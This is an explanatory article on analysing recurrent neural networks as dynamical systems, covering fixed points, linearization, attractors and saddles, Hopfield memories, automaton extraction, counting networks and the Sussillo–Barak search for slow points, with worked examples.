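# Dynamical-systems analysis of recurrent neural networks: fixed points, attractors and perturbation experiments

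## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems: the basic ideas

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network whose units feed their activity back into one another, so its activity at one moment depends on its activity the moment before. Engineers have used RNNs for speech, text and other sequences, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. Because an RNN repeatedly applies the same update to its internal activity, it is also a dynamical system, like a pendulum. Researchers can therefore ask the same questions about its activity as about a pendulum's motion, such as where it comes to rest and whether it returns there after a disturbance.

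### One rule, applied over and over

Let $h(t)$ be the list of all unit activities at step $t$, and $x(t)$ the input at that step. The whole network is then a single map,

$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)),$$

with the same $F$ at every step. The vector $h$ is the *state* of the network. For a network of $N$ units it is a point in an $N$-dimensional *state space*, and as the network runs the point traces out a path, its *trajectory*. With two units one could follow this with a pencil on graph paper. With a thousand the idea is the same, except that nobody can draw it.

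Much of the neuroscience literature works in continuous time instead and writes the network as a *flow*, an equation for the velocity of the state rather than for its next value. In 2013 the neuroscientists Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, used a standard form of it:

$$\dot h_i = -h_i + \sum_k W_{ik}\, r(h_k) + \sum_k B_{ik}\, x_k .$$

Each unit's activity decays (the $-h_i$ term), while the other units raise or lower it through the connection weights $W$ and a squashing function $r$ such as tanh. The input acts through its own weights $B$. Any computer simulation of a flow divides time into small steps, which turns the flow back into a map.

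### Why the weights are not an explanation

Every weight in a trained RNN can be inspected, but this does little to explain how the network works. Sussillo and Barak attribute the difficulty to training, which specifies the outputs a network should produce but not how it should produce them. A network built by hand would still be partly hard to understand. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, compare the problem to understanding water, whose wetness and freezing arise from interactions among simple three-atom molecules. Nobody would predict these properties from a diagram of the parts.

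The size of the difference between two recurrent networks' weights is an unreliable guide to how differently they behave. Consider a network of one unit, $h(t+1) = \tanh(w\,h(t))$. With $w = 0.9$, the activity decays to zero from any starting value. With $w = 1.1$, it settles at about $+0.50$ or $-0.50$, depending on the sign of its starting value, so the unit can store one bit. In a large network, renumbering the units rearranges the entries of the weight matrix but leaves the behaviour unchanged. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), networks trained on the same task differ widely in their weights but share the layout of their fixed points, though the claim about fixed points is contested.

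A network's fixed points and attractors are easier to find when its weights are symmetric, meaning that unit A acts on unit B exactly as B acts on A. For such networks, Khona and Fiete describe an energy function, computed from the weights, that decreases as the network's state changes. Training seldom produces symmetric weights, so the analyst of a trained network has to find the fixed points and attractors another way.

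### Frozen inputs and fixed points

When an RNN reads a sentence, each word changes the rule by which the network's state moves. Externally driven systems like this are much harder to analyze mathematically than self-contained ones. An input $x$ held at one value, zero or any other, is called a *frozen input*, and it makes the network a self-contained system. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), which analyzes networks that classify users' requests, therefore looks for fixed points with the input set to zero.

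A *fixed point* is a state that the update then leaves unchanged, $F(h^*, x^*) = h^*$, or in a flow a state of zero velocity. A pendulum hanging straight down is at a fixed point, and so is one balanced perfectly upright. (Some textbooks keep "equilibrium" for flows and "fixed point" for maps; the RNN literature mostly uses "fixed point" for both.)

Fixed points depend on both the network and the frozen input. With zero input, the one-unit network with $w = 1.1$ has three fixed points, at $-0.50$, $0$ and $+0.50$. With a constant input of 0.1 inside the tanh, it has only one, near $0.70$. If the unit starts at $-0.50$ and this input switches on, the state rises slowly towards $0.70$. If the input switches off after six steps, the state has reached $-0.04$ and returns to $-0.50$. If it switches off after seven, the state has reached $+0.06$ and continues to $+0.50$. Although the input changes,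 the whole trajectory can be explained by analysing the network separately at each of the two input values.

### Jacobians, modes and how long they last

To find out what happens near a fixed point, give the state a small displacement $\delta$ and see what one update does to it. The *Jacobian* $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the update: its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the change in unit $i$'s next activity per unit of change in unit $j$'s present activity. To first order,

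$$\delta(t+1) \approx J\,\delta(t),$$

and replacing the network near the chosen state by this linear rule is *linearization*. A second Jacobian, $J_{\text{in}}$, holds the derivatives with respect to the input. In the linear picture a small input $x$ that had its first effect $k$ steps ago contributes $J^k J_{\text{in}}\, x$ to the present displacement.

In Sussillo and Barak's flow, the Jacobian has the entries $W_{ij}\, r'(h_j)$, with 1 subtracted on the diagonal. Each weight is multiplied by the slope of the squashing function at the sending unit's current activity. When a unit is far into saturation, this slope is near zero, so even its strong outgoing connections contribute little to the Jacobian. The same weights therefore give a different linear system in each part of state space.

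A *mode* is an eigenvector of $J$ together with its eigenvalue $\lambda$. A displacement of the state along the eigenvector keeps its direction, and each update multiplies it by $\lambda$. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe a displacement that also rotates, so the state spirals.

| | Map | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | $F(h^*) = h^*$ | $f(h^*) = 0$ |
| Factor on a displacement after time $t$ | $\lambda^t$ | $e^{\lambda t}$ |
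| The mode decays if | $\lvert\lambda\rvert < 1$ | real part of $\lambda$ is negative |
| The mode grows if | $\lvert\lambda\rvert > 1$ | real part of $\lambda$ is positive |
| Time constant of a decaying mode | $-1/\ln\lvert\lambda\rvert$ steps | $-1/\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda$ |

A fixed point is stable if all its modes decay and unstable if even one grows. The two columns express the same rule. If a flow is sampled once every $\Delta$ time units, a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes a map mode with eigenvalue $e^{\lambda\Delta}$, whose size is below 1 exactly when the real part of $\lambda$ is negative. But the same eigenvalue can mean stability in a flow and instability in a map, which makes it easy to misread a paper. For example, Colombo (2025), in *Notes of Nonlinear Dynamics*, works through the map that takes $x$ to $4x(1-x)$, which has a fixed point at $3/4$ with eigenvalue $-2$. That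 eigenvalue would make the fixed point stable in a flow, but in the map it is unstable because every step doubles a small displacement and flips its sign.

The time constant in the table is the number of steps in which a displacement shrinks to about 37% of its size. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, derive it by setting $\lambda^t$ equal to $e^{-t/\tau}$ and solving for $\tau$. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives about 9.5, and 0.99 gives 99.5. A network's capacity for long memory therefore depends almost entirely on eigenvalues within a few hundredths below 1.

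### Attractors, saddles and the boundaries between them

An *attractor* is a state or set of states to which all nearby trajectories converge. The simplest case is a stable fixed point, like the resting position of a marble at the bottom of a bowl. An attractor can also be a *limit cycle*, a closed loop that the state follows forever. A pendulum clock has a limit cycle, so its swing gradually returns to its usual width after a knock. Attractors can also be chaotic, in which case the state keeps moving without ever repeating.

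A fixed point is a *saddle* if some of its modes decay and others grow. It resembles a mountain pass, where the slopes on either side lead down to the pass and the path leads down and away from it in both directions. Sussillo and Barak point out that simulation will not ordinarily find a saddle, since running a system forwards finds attractors and running it backwards finds points that repel in every direction. They still count saddles among the most informative landmarks. A saddle with a single growing mode can gather states from a large volume of state space and send them to two different attractors.

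The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of starting states that end there, and the boundary between two basins is the *separatrix*. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate both with a model neuron that can either stay at rest or fire rhythmically with the same parameters. Its resting point and its limit cycle each have a basin, and the separatrix consists of the states that flow into a saddle between them. Noise can push the neuron's state across the separatrix, so that it starts firing even though its parameters haven't changed. The location of the separatrix matters more than that of the attractors for predicting the effect of a perturbation, which is why *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025) maps it directly.

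### A worked example in two dimensions

Sussillo and Barak use a system of two variables that one can solve by hand. Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two components of the state, and there is no input:

$$\dot x_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = \tfrac12 x_1 - x_2 .$$

At a fixed point both right-hand sides are zero. The second equation gives $x_2 = x_1/2$, and putting this into the first leaves $(1 - x_1^2)\,x_1/2 = 0$. So $x_1$ is 0, 1 or $-1$, and the fixed points are $(0,0)$, $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(-1,-\tfrac12)$. The Jacobian is

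$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -2x_1x_2 & 1 - x_1^2 \\ \tfrac12 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(0,0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(\pm1, \pm\tfrac12) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the origin, the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 + \lambda - \tfrac12 = 0$, so $\lambda = (-1 \pm \sqrt3)/2$, or about $0.37$ and $-1.37$. One mode grows and the other decays, so the origin is a saddle. At the other two fixed points, the matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, both $-1$, so both points are attractors.

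The eigenvectors at the origin have the form $(1, \lambda)$. The state approaches the origin along the steep direction $(1, -1.37)$ and leaves along the shallow direction $(1, 0.37)$, either up and to the right towards one attractor or down and to the left towards the other. The incoming mode decays almost four times as fast as the outgoing one grows. A trajectory that starts close to the steep line moves quickly towards the origin, slows down near it, and then drifts off to one side.

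The separatrix also follows that steep line through the origin, but bends farther out. Since $\dot x_1$ is zero wherever $x_1 = \pm1$, no trajectory can cross those two vertical lines, and the separatrix runs up alongside $x_1 = -1$ at the top left and down alongside $x_1 = 1$ at the bottom right. Every trajectory that starts to the right of the separatrix ends at $(1, \tfrac12)$, and every trajectory that starts to the left ends at $(-1, -\tfrac12)$. For instance, a trajectory starting at $(-0.5, 0.6)$ ends at the left attractor, while one starting at $(-0.5, 0.9)$ ends at the right attractor, even though its starting point is closer to the left one in straight-line distance.

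At the attractors, the eigenvalue $-1$ occurs twice but has only one eigenvector. As a result, a displacement of size $a$ in $x_1$ alone causes a displacement of $\tfrac{a}{2}\,t\,e^{-t}$ in $x_2$, which grows for one time unit before it decays. The eigenvalues determine where the state ends up, but not the path it takes. In large networks, the detour can be substantial. Khona and Fiete mention non-symmetric networks, dominated by inhibition, in which a push drives the activity far from the only attractor before it returns.

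### When the linear picture holds

This analysis depends on the linear system approximating the real one well. The usual justification is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearization near a *hyperbolic* fixed point. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) also cite this theorem in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*. A fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the linearization lies on the stability boundary, which means that no eigenvalue has size exactly 1 in a map or a real part of zero in a flow. All three fixed points in the worked example are hyperbolic.

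The theorem does not specify how far "near" extends. As a working criterion, Sussillo and Barak require the linear term of the Taylor expansion to be larger than both the quadratic term and the constant term, which is the velocity at the chosen state. Slow points, where the state barely moves, can also meet this criterion, so their numerical search looks for both fixed points and slow points. In the example, the first term neglected by linearizing at the origin is $-x_1^2x_2$. The linear system therefore overestimates the horizontal velocity by about a tenth at $x_1 = 0.3$ and by a factor of five at $x_1 = 0.9$.

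Linearization can be wrong on the stability boundary. Colombo's examples include $\dot x = -x^3$ and $\dot x = x^3(1-x)$. Both have eigenvalue 0 at the origin, so in the linearized system a displaced state stays where it is, but the first system actually returns to the origin and the second moves away from it. Linearization also fails for the one-unit network with $w = 1$. The linearized network preserves any activity forever, whereas the activity of the real unit falls from 1 to about 0.04 after a thousand steps.

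This would be a technicality if networks had no use for the boundary, but holding a graded quantity calls for it. A *line attractor* is a continuous line of fixed points that draws the state in from the sides and leaves it alone along its length, like a level gutter in which a ball stays wherever one puts it. Khona and Fiete's recipe for one is feedback that exactly cancels decay. Take two linear units, each of which receives half its own activity and half the other's:

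$$\dot r_1 = -r_1 + \tfrac12(r_1 + r_2), \qquad \dot r_2 = -r_2 + \tfrac12(r_1 + r_2).$$

The difference $r_1 - r_2$ decays with eigenvalue $-1$, while the sum $r_1 + r_2$ has eigenvalue 0 and stays constant. Every state with $r_1 = r_2$ is therefore a fixed point, and none of these fixed points is hyperbolic because one eigenvalue is 0.

Weakening the feedback by one per cent gives the sum an eigenvalue of $-0.01$, and the line of fixed points collapses to a single one at zero. The line becomes a *slow manifold*, a smooth surface (here a line) that the state reaches quickly and then drifts along slowly. The state reaches it in about one time unit and drifts along it with a time constant of 100. The network therefore loses about a tenth of the stored value in a task that lasts ten time units, and practically all of it in one that lasts a thousand. Smith and colleagues acknowledge non-hyperbolic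 fixed points as a possible gap in the theory but write that these points have not caused much trouble in practice. That is believable for short tasks, where slow drift is hard to distinguish from no drift.

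## 1982–2012: designed attractors and the first trained networks taken apart

### Memories as attractors

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) proposed a recurrent network that retrieves a whole item from part of it, such as a full journal reference from one author's name and a year. Each stored item is an attractor. A partial or misspelt item is a starting state in the basin of the matching attractor, so the network recovers the stored item by running until its state stops changing.

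Each unit is on or off, written here as $+1$ and $-1$ (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0). The weight between units $i$ and $j$ is a sum over the stored patterns $p^1, p^2, \dots$:

$$W_{ij} = \sum_s p^s_i\, p^s_j, \qquad W_{ii} = 0 .$$

Each pattern adds 1 to the weight between two units if they agree in that pattern and subtracts 1 if they disagree, so the weights are symmetric. The units update one at a time in random order. Each takes the sign of its total input $\sum_j W_{ij} s_j$, or keeps its current state if that input is zero.

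Hopfield's proof that this process stops uses an energy, $E = -\tfrac12 \sum_{ij} W_{ij} s_i s_j$. When unit $i$ changes by $\Delta s_i$, symmetry makes the change in energy

$$\Delta E = -\Delta s_i \sum_j W_{ij} s_j .$$

The sum is the unit's input. A unit changes only towards the sign of its input, so the two factors have the same sign and every change lowers $E$. The network therefore can't return to a state it has left, and since it has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing. This argument requires the units to update one at a time. Two units joined by a weight of $+1$, started at $(+1,-1)$ and updated together, swap values forever.

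A network of three units that stores the single pattern $(+1,+1,-1)$ has weights $W_{12} = 1$ and $W_{13} = W_{23} = -1$. The stored pattern has energy $-3$, as does its mirror image $(-1,-1,+1)$, which the rule always stores too. The other six states all have energy $+1$. From $(+1,+1,+1)$, the third unit receives an input of $-1-1 = -2$ and flips to $-1$, which restores the pattern, while the other two units receive zero and do not change. Each of the six states is one such flip away from one of the two attractors, so the eight states divide into two basins of four.

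As more patterns are stored, each one disturbs the recall of the others. In Hopfield's 0/1 version with 100 units and ten random patterns, the pattern being recalled contributes 50 to a unit's input, and the other nine add noise with a typical size of about 21. That gives each unit a 0.9% chance of error and the whole pattern about a 40% chance of being perfectly stable; his simulations gave 60%. He found that recall broke down at about $0.15N$ patterns for $N$ units, close to the classical limit of $0.138N$ given in *Storing Infinite Dynamical Attractors in Nonreciprocal Associative Neural Networks* (Aguilera and De Martino, 2026). The network also has unintended attractors. In networks of 30 units with five stored patterns, about 10% of random starts ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

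The energy argument fails without symmetry, but when Hopfield simulated 30 units with random asymmetric weights, most runs still reached a stable state. A few entered a two-state cycle, and others wandered chaotically within a small region. In 1984, he reported in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* that units with continuous activity share the main properties of on/off units. Aguilera and De Martino use asymmetry to store cycles and a chaotic attractor as memories. Their networks hold far more cycles when the cycles have different frequencies than when they all have the same frequency.

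### Reading automata out of trained networks

Hopfield chose the attractors first and computed the weights from them. When a network is trained, a learning algorithm finds the weights, and researchers must then work out what attractors they produce. Around 1990, researchers began doing this with small networks trained on *formal languages*, sets of symbol strings defined by an exact rule. The simplest class, the *regular* languages, can be recognized by a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of discrete states that can change state as it reads each symbol. For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of a's needs two states, "even" and "odd". It switches between them when it reads an a and stays in the same state when it reads a b.

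If a network has learned such a language, it may contain the automaton. To extract it, researchers run the network on many strings, record its state after each symbol and group the recorded states into clusters. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton, and the network's moves between clusters become the transitions. A toy network with a single unit is an ideal case. The unit follows $h \to \tanh(2h)$ when it reads b and $h \to \tanh(-2h)$ when it reads a. Starting at $0.96$, it stays there on b and jumps to $-0.96$ on a. Each step shrinks small errors to about a sixth of their size, so the recorded states form two tight clusters and the extracted automaton is exactly right.

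Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, objected that the same procedure can return an automaton where there is none. Two states of an automaton count as the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs, whereas clustering groups network states that are close together now. In a chaotic system, nearby states move apart. Kolen's simplest example is the map $x \to 4x(1-x)$, with output A when $x$ is below one half and B when it is above. The values 0.1 and 0.2 both give A, but their successors are 0.36 and 0.64, which give A and B. The extracted machine therefore appears random, although the system is deterministic. Finer clusters only postpone the problem. Kolen also built a three-unit recurrent network and started it from a thousand states within a distance of 0.01. After 17 steps some of the states gave A and others B, and after 50 they had spread across the whole attractor.

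His other argument, which does not rely on chaos, uses a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer records at regular intervals whether the dot is to the right or the left of a line. One turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly equal length. The strings from wheels of many speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognize, because recognizing it requires matching two counts of any size. This language is *context-free*. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels produce three matched runs, and the language moves up to the more complex *context-sensitive* class. The wheels haven't changed, so the complexity came from the observer's choice of regions.

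Kolen describes two replies to the objection. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth replaced the continuous state update with a step function, which forces the network into discrete states, and kept the continuous function only for training. Das and Mozer built clustering into the training, so that stable clusters formed as the network learned. Both methods produce networks whose automata are real, but neither helps with an ordinary network that is already trained. Kolen concedes that the objection doesn't matter to an engineer who wants the automaton and will discard the network.

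Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its state space to mimic the smallest automaton that can perform it. If the computation is also robust to noise, each automaton state has its own separate region of state space. These regions constrain which attractors can exist when the input is held constant. In a network that tracks whether the number of a's is even or odd, holding the input at b must leave at least one attractor in each region, and holding it at a must send the state back and forth between the regions forever. The toy unit meets both conditions. Motion within a region can be arbitrarily complicated, even chaotic, as long as every point in the region goes to the correct next region.

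The theorem assumes that the network performs the computation on strings of every length, which no finite test can establish, so it does not refute Kolen. It does explain why extraction works well on networks that have plainly mastered a regular language. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, recovered faithful automata for all the Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages. Their success is strong evidence for the method in that favourable case, but provides little evidence about networks trained on anything else.

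### Networks that count

The next test was a language that no finite automaton can recognize. The usual choice was $a^n b^n$, a run of a's followed by equally many b's, which requires a machine to count. *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, by Rodriguez and Wiles, illustrates how a single number $z$ can hold the count. It starts at 0, each a replaces $z$ with $\tfrac12 z + \tfrac12$, and each b undoes one such step by replacing $z$ with $2z - 1$. The string aaabbb gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and the return to 0 marks the end. The count is stored as the distance between $z$ and the point $z = 1$, which is an attractor with eigenvalue $\tfrac12$ while the input is a and a repelling point with eigenvalue 2 while the input is b.

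Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 networks, each with two recurrent units, to predict the next symbol in strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, with $n$ up to 11. They expected one unit's activity to rise steadily with the number of a's. In their best network, which handled strings up to $n = 18$, both units oscillated instead. Wiles and Elman compared the oscillations to a spring, winding inwards while the a's arrive and then unwinding outwards for the same number of b's.

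*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995) explains the oscillation by linearizing such networks at one fixed point for each input, with that input held constant. The table gives the largest eigenvalue at each of the two fixed points for four networks, and the value that would make the b steps exactly undo the a steps.

| Longest $n$ handled | Eigenvalue under a | Eigenvalue under b | Exact match for b |
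|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 4.13 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 2.45 |
| 16 | −0.710 | −1.455 | −1.41 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | −1.57 |

The two networks that generalized beyond their training have nearly matched eigenvalues. Theirs are also negative, so the state hops from one side of the fixed point to the other, which accounts for the oscillation. The point under b is a saddle, and the attractor under a lies almost exactly on the line along which that saddle draws states in. When the first b arrives, the state therefore lands near the saddle, at a distance that still encodes the count. (The network in the second row had no repelling point under b at all, so the analysis used the state that moved least, an early use of a slow point.)

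*A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman, 1999) gives the fuller account of this way of counting up and down. Rodriguez and Wiles also tried a restricted palindrome language, in which the network must hold one count while making another. No network learned the whole training set, though the best one handled some strings much longer than any it was trained on. It used several interacting counters rather than a stack, the last-in, first-out store that a computer scientist would have used.

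Precision limits how high these networks can count. In the one-number counter, 20 a's leave the state about a millionth away from 1, and any noise larger than that erases the count. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that arbitrarily small noise reduces such systems to the power of finite automata. Casey had reached a similar conclusion for recurrent networks, but his proof was faulty and he later corrected it in *Correction to Proof*. Units with unbounded activity don't have to fit every count into a fixed range, so they can count exactly in principle, but El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, report that training generally fails to produce exact counting.

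### Small weight changes, different attractors

Further training could also make the counting networks worse. Wiles and Elman found that after two million training inputs, four of their 20 networks handled strings up to at least $n = 12$. After three million, none managed more than $n = 11$, and many had reverted to predicting a repeat of the last symbol.

Kenji Doya explained in 1992 why learning in recurrent networks need not be gradual. Training changes the weights in small steps, but the set of attractors can change abruptly along the way, at a *bifurcation*. For example, a single unit with a constant bias $b$ that follows $h(t+1) = \tanh(2h(t) + b)$ has attractors near $-0.74$ and $+0.99$ when $b = 0.53$. When $b$ increases to $0.54$, the lower attractor merges with a nearby unstable fixed point and both disappear. A state that would have stayed at $-0.74$ now rises slowly for a few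 dozen steps and settles near $+0.99$.

Gradient descent works badly near a bifurcation because it uses the gradient at the current weights to predict the effect of the next step. Just before the bifurcation, at $b = 0.53$, the lower resting state is about fifty times as sensitive to the bias as it is at $b = 0$. A gradient computed there doesn't predict the network's behavior just after the bifurcation, and the training loss can jump. Yet a network may have to cross a bifurcation to learn its task. In the successful counting networks, holding the input at the letter b gives a saddle with an eigenvalue below $-1$. A network that starts with an attractor there can only get such a saddle by changing its set of attractors. Wiles and Elman did not establish that the lost solutions disappeared at bifurcations, since a slight mismatch between the two eigenvalues would also have ruined the count.

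### Chaos and FORCE training

Meanwhile, physicists were studying large untrained networks. In the standard flow of the previous section, with no input and each weight drawn at random with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$, zero activity is a fixed point. For large $N$, the eigenvalues of the weight matrix fill a disc of radius $g$, and the decay term shifts them all by $-1$. If $g$ is below 1, every mode therefore decays and activity dies out. If $g$ is above 1, many modes grow until the squashing function limits them. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers showed in 1988 that the resulting activity is chaotic.

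Chaotic activity is unreliable, but it contains many patterns that can be combined to produce an output. In 2009 Sussillo and Abbott used these patterns in a training method called FORCE. The output is a weighted sum of the units' activities, and fixed random connections feed it back into the network. Training adjusts only the output weights, but because of the feedback this is equivalent to adding a matrix to the recurrent weights, so it also changes the network's dynamics. FORCE corrects the output weights so quickly that the error is small almost from the start. The network therefore receives nearly correct feedback throughout training, and it learns from activity similar to what it must later sustain without further training.

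Researchers are still studying how learned feedback suppresses chaos. Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyzes a slower learning rule with the same feedback arrangement and a constant target. As the output grows during training, the network crosses a bifurcation beyond which the chaotic fluctuations are no longer self-sustaining. The learning rate affects when this happens but not the output level at which it happens. The theory agrees with simulations, though a constant target is about the easiest possible task.

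FORCE produced capable networks, including the thousand-unit memory network that Sussillo and Barak later trained, but it didn't explain how they worked. The methods used on counting networks did not carry over, because they relied on drawing the state space. In a two-unit network, one can draw arrows showing how the state changes and see where the saddle is. The state space of a thousand-unit network can't be drawn this way, and simulation alone doesn't find saddles, so the points that determine which attractor the network reaches remained unidentified. Wiles and Elman had already expected larger hidden layers to be a major challenge.

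## 2013–2018: finding fixed points and slow points by minimizing speed

In 2013 Sussillo and Barak published a method for finding saddles in networks whose state spaces have far too many dimensions to plot. They calculated how fast the state would move from any point in state space, and used an optimization routine to look for points where that speed was close to zero. The search does not run the network, so it can find fixed points that repel the state as easily as those that attract it.

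### The speed function

For a flow $\dot h = f(h)$ with a frozen input, Sussillo and Barak define

$$q(h) = \tfrac12\, |f(h)|^2 ,$$

which is half the squared length of the velocity. In physics this would be the kinetic energy of an object of unit mass. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. For a map, the step $F(h) - h$ takes the place of the velocity.

Minimizing $q$ can find saddles that the running system moves away from. The earlier two-variable example has a saddle at the origin and attractors at $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(-1,-\tfrac12)$. A system started at $(0.2, 0.1)$ moves away from the saddle and ends at $(1,\tfrac12)$. A search that starts at the same state and always moves towards lower $q$ ends at the saddle. Squaring the velocity discards its direction, so $q$ rises on all sides of the origin even though the state flows in along one line and out along another.

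A minimum of $q$ does not have to be a fixed point. At any minimum the gradient of $q$ is zero, and this gradient is $J^{\mathsf T} f$, the transposed Jacobian times the velocity. It can vanish in three ways:

- The velocity is zero. The state is then a fixed point, and $q$ has its lowest possible value.
- The whole Jacobian is zero, so that no small displacement changes the velocity. In a network of $N$ units, $N^2$ entries would have to vanish at the same state, which is unlikely.
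- Neither is zero, but their product is. Small displacements then change the velocity only at right angles to itself, which leaves the speed the same to first order. This requires just one zero eigenvalue, and Sussillo and Barak found that it was the usual explanation for local minima in RNNs.

The third case gives a place where the state slows down without stopping. Sussillo and Barak call it a *ghost* of a fixed point.

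### The search, step by step

1. Run the trained network on its task, record the states it passes through, and pick a random sample of them as starting points. A search from arbitrary states could find fixed points that the network never comes near.
2. Freeze the input. If the inputs are brief pulses and the question is what happens between them, the frozen value is zero. If a constant input tells the network what to do, the search has to include it, since the fixed points may not exist without it.
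3. Minimize $q$ from each starting point. Sussillo and Barak used a general-purpose routine in MATLAB and supplied it with the exact gradient. For the second derivatives they used $J^{\mathsf T} J$, an approximation that becomes exact as the velocity goes to zero.
4. Look at the final value of $q$. If it is as small as the routine's tolerance, the point counts as a fixed point. If the routine has converged at a larger value, the point is a ghost. To collect slow points instead, stop each run as soon as $q$ falls below a chosen cutoff.
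5. Merge points that are practically identical.
6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point, and from it the modes.
7. Count the growing modes to classify each point as an attractor, a saddle or a point that repels in every direction.
8. Start the network just off each saddle, once on either side along each growing mode, and record where it goes.

The last step shows which attractors lie on the two sides of each saddle, and so connects the points into an account of how the network behaves.

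### Three bits of memory

The first trained network that Sussillo and Barak analyzed had 1,000 units, three inputs and three outputs, and stored three independent bits. Each input was zero except for occasional brief pulses of $+1$ or $-1$. The matching output had to take the sign of the latest pulse, hold it until the next one, and ignore pulses on the other two inputs. Engineers call such a device a flip-flop. Three bits have eight combinations, so the network needed eight memories.

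Sussillo and Barak trained a three-bit flip-flop network with FORCE and recorded all 24 transitions in which one bit changes. They drew 600 starting states from those recordings, minimized the network's speed from each one, and found 26 distinct fixed points.

| Growing modes | Fixed points | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Each holds one of the eight memories |
| 1 | 16 | The state leaves towards one memory or another |
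| 4 | 2 | Paths lead to three memories, with no obvious use |

The saddles with one growing mode explain how a short pulse can cause a lasting change. Each has 999 decaying modes and lies between two memories. A pulse only has to push the state past the saddle, and the network's own dynamics then carry it to the other memory after the pulse ends. When Sussillo and Barak used weaker pulses, the state passed closer to the saddle, as this account predicts.

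The training procedure did not specify eight attractors with saddles between them. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, which Sussillo and Barak contrast with networks designed to store eight patterns, where these extra saddles do not appear. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports the eight attractors for every architecture it tested on the task, so they are not specific to FORCE or to one kind of unit.

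### Fifty-one sine waves

A network that produces a rhythm never comes to rest, so fixed points are a less obvious way to explain it. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to output a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time. The size of a constant input set the frequency. Each input value defined a different dynamical system, so they ran the search separately for each of the 51 values.

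For each wave, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state followed. For the four slowest waves, they also found a second fixed point outside the loop, which they set aside. Every central fixed point had 198 decaying modes and one pair of growing modes with complex eigenvalues, so a state near it spirals outwards. The imaginary part of the eigenvalue gives the speed of rotation, which agreed closely with the frequency the network had been trained to produce.

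This agreement is surprising because the state circles far from the fixed point, where the linear approximation might have been useless. To check the approximation, Sussillo and Barak compared terms of the Taylor expansion. The linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term along all 51 loops.

But the eigenvalue explains only the frequency of the sine wave. In the linear system the spiral would grow forever, so the size of the loop, and therefore the wave's amplitude, depends on the nonlinear terms that linearization leaves out.

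### A system with no fixed point

Slow points are harder to justify than fixed points, since the state does eventually leave them. Sussillo and Barak make the case with a second two-variable system:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 - \left(x_1^2 + \tfrac14 + a\right), \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - x_2 .$$

At a fixed point, $x_2 = x_1$ and $(x_1 - \tfrac12)^2 = -a$. If $a$ is negative, there are two solutions, an attractor and a saddle. They merge at $a = 0$, and for positive $a$ there is no fixed point.

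The speed function still has a minimum when $a$ is slightly above zero. It lies at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12 + \tfrac{a}{2})$, where both components of the velocity are $-\tfrac{a}{2}$ and $q = a^2/4$. The Jacobian there is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by $(1,1)$ gives zero, and multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ gives $-2$ times that vector, so the eigenvalues are 0 and $-2$. (Sussillo and Barak print the second as $-\sqrt2$, but their matrix gives $-2$.) The velocity points along $(1,1)$, the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, so this is the third kind of minimum.

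The fast mode brings the state close to a single path within about one unit of time. To see how long the state then takes to get past the ghost, let $s$ be its remaining distance from the ghost, measured in either coordinate. For small $a$,

$$\dot s \approx -\tfrac12\,(s^2 + a).$$

Integrating this from far on one side to far on the other gives a passage time of about $2\pi/\sqrt a$. At $a = 0.01$ that is 63 time units, more than a hundred times the fast mode's time constant of 0.5. At $a = 0.0001$ it is 628. In a task that lasts 20 time units, a state that arrives at the ghost with $a = 0.0001$ would behave almost exactly as if it had reached a fixed point.

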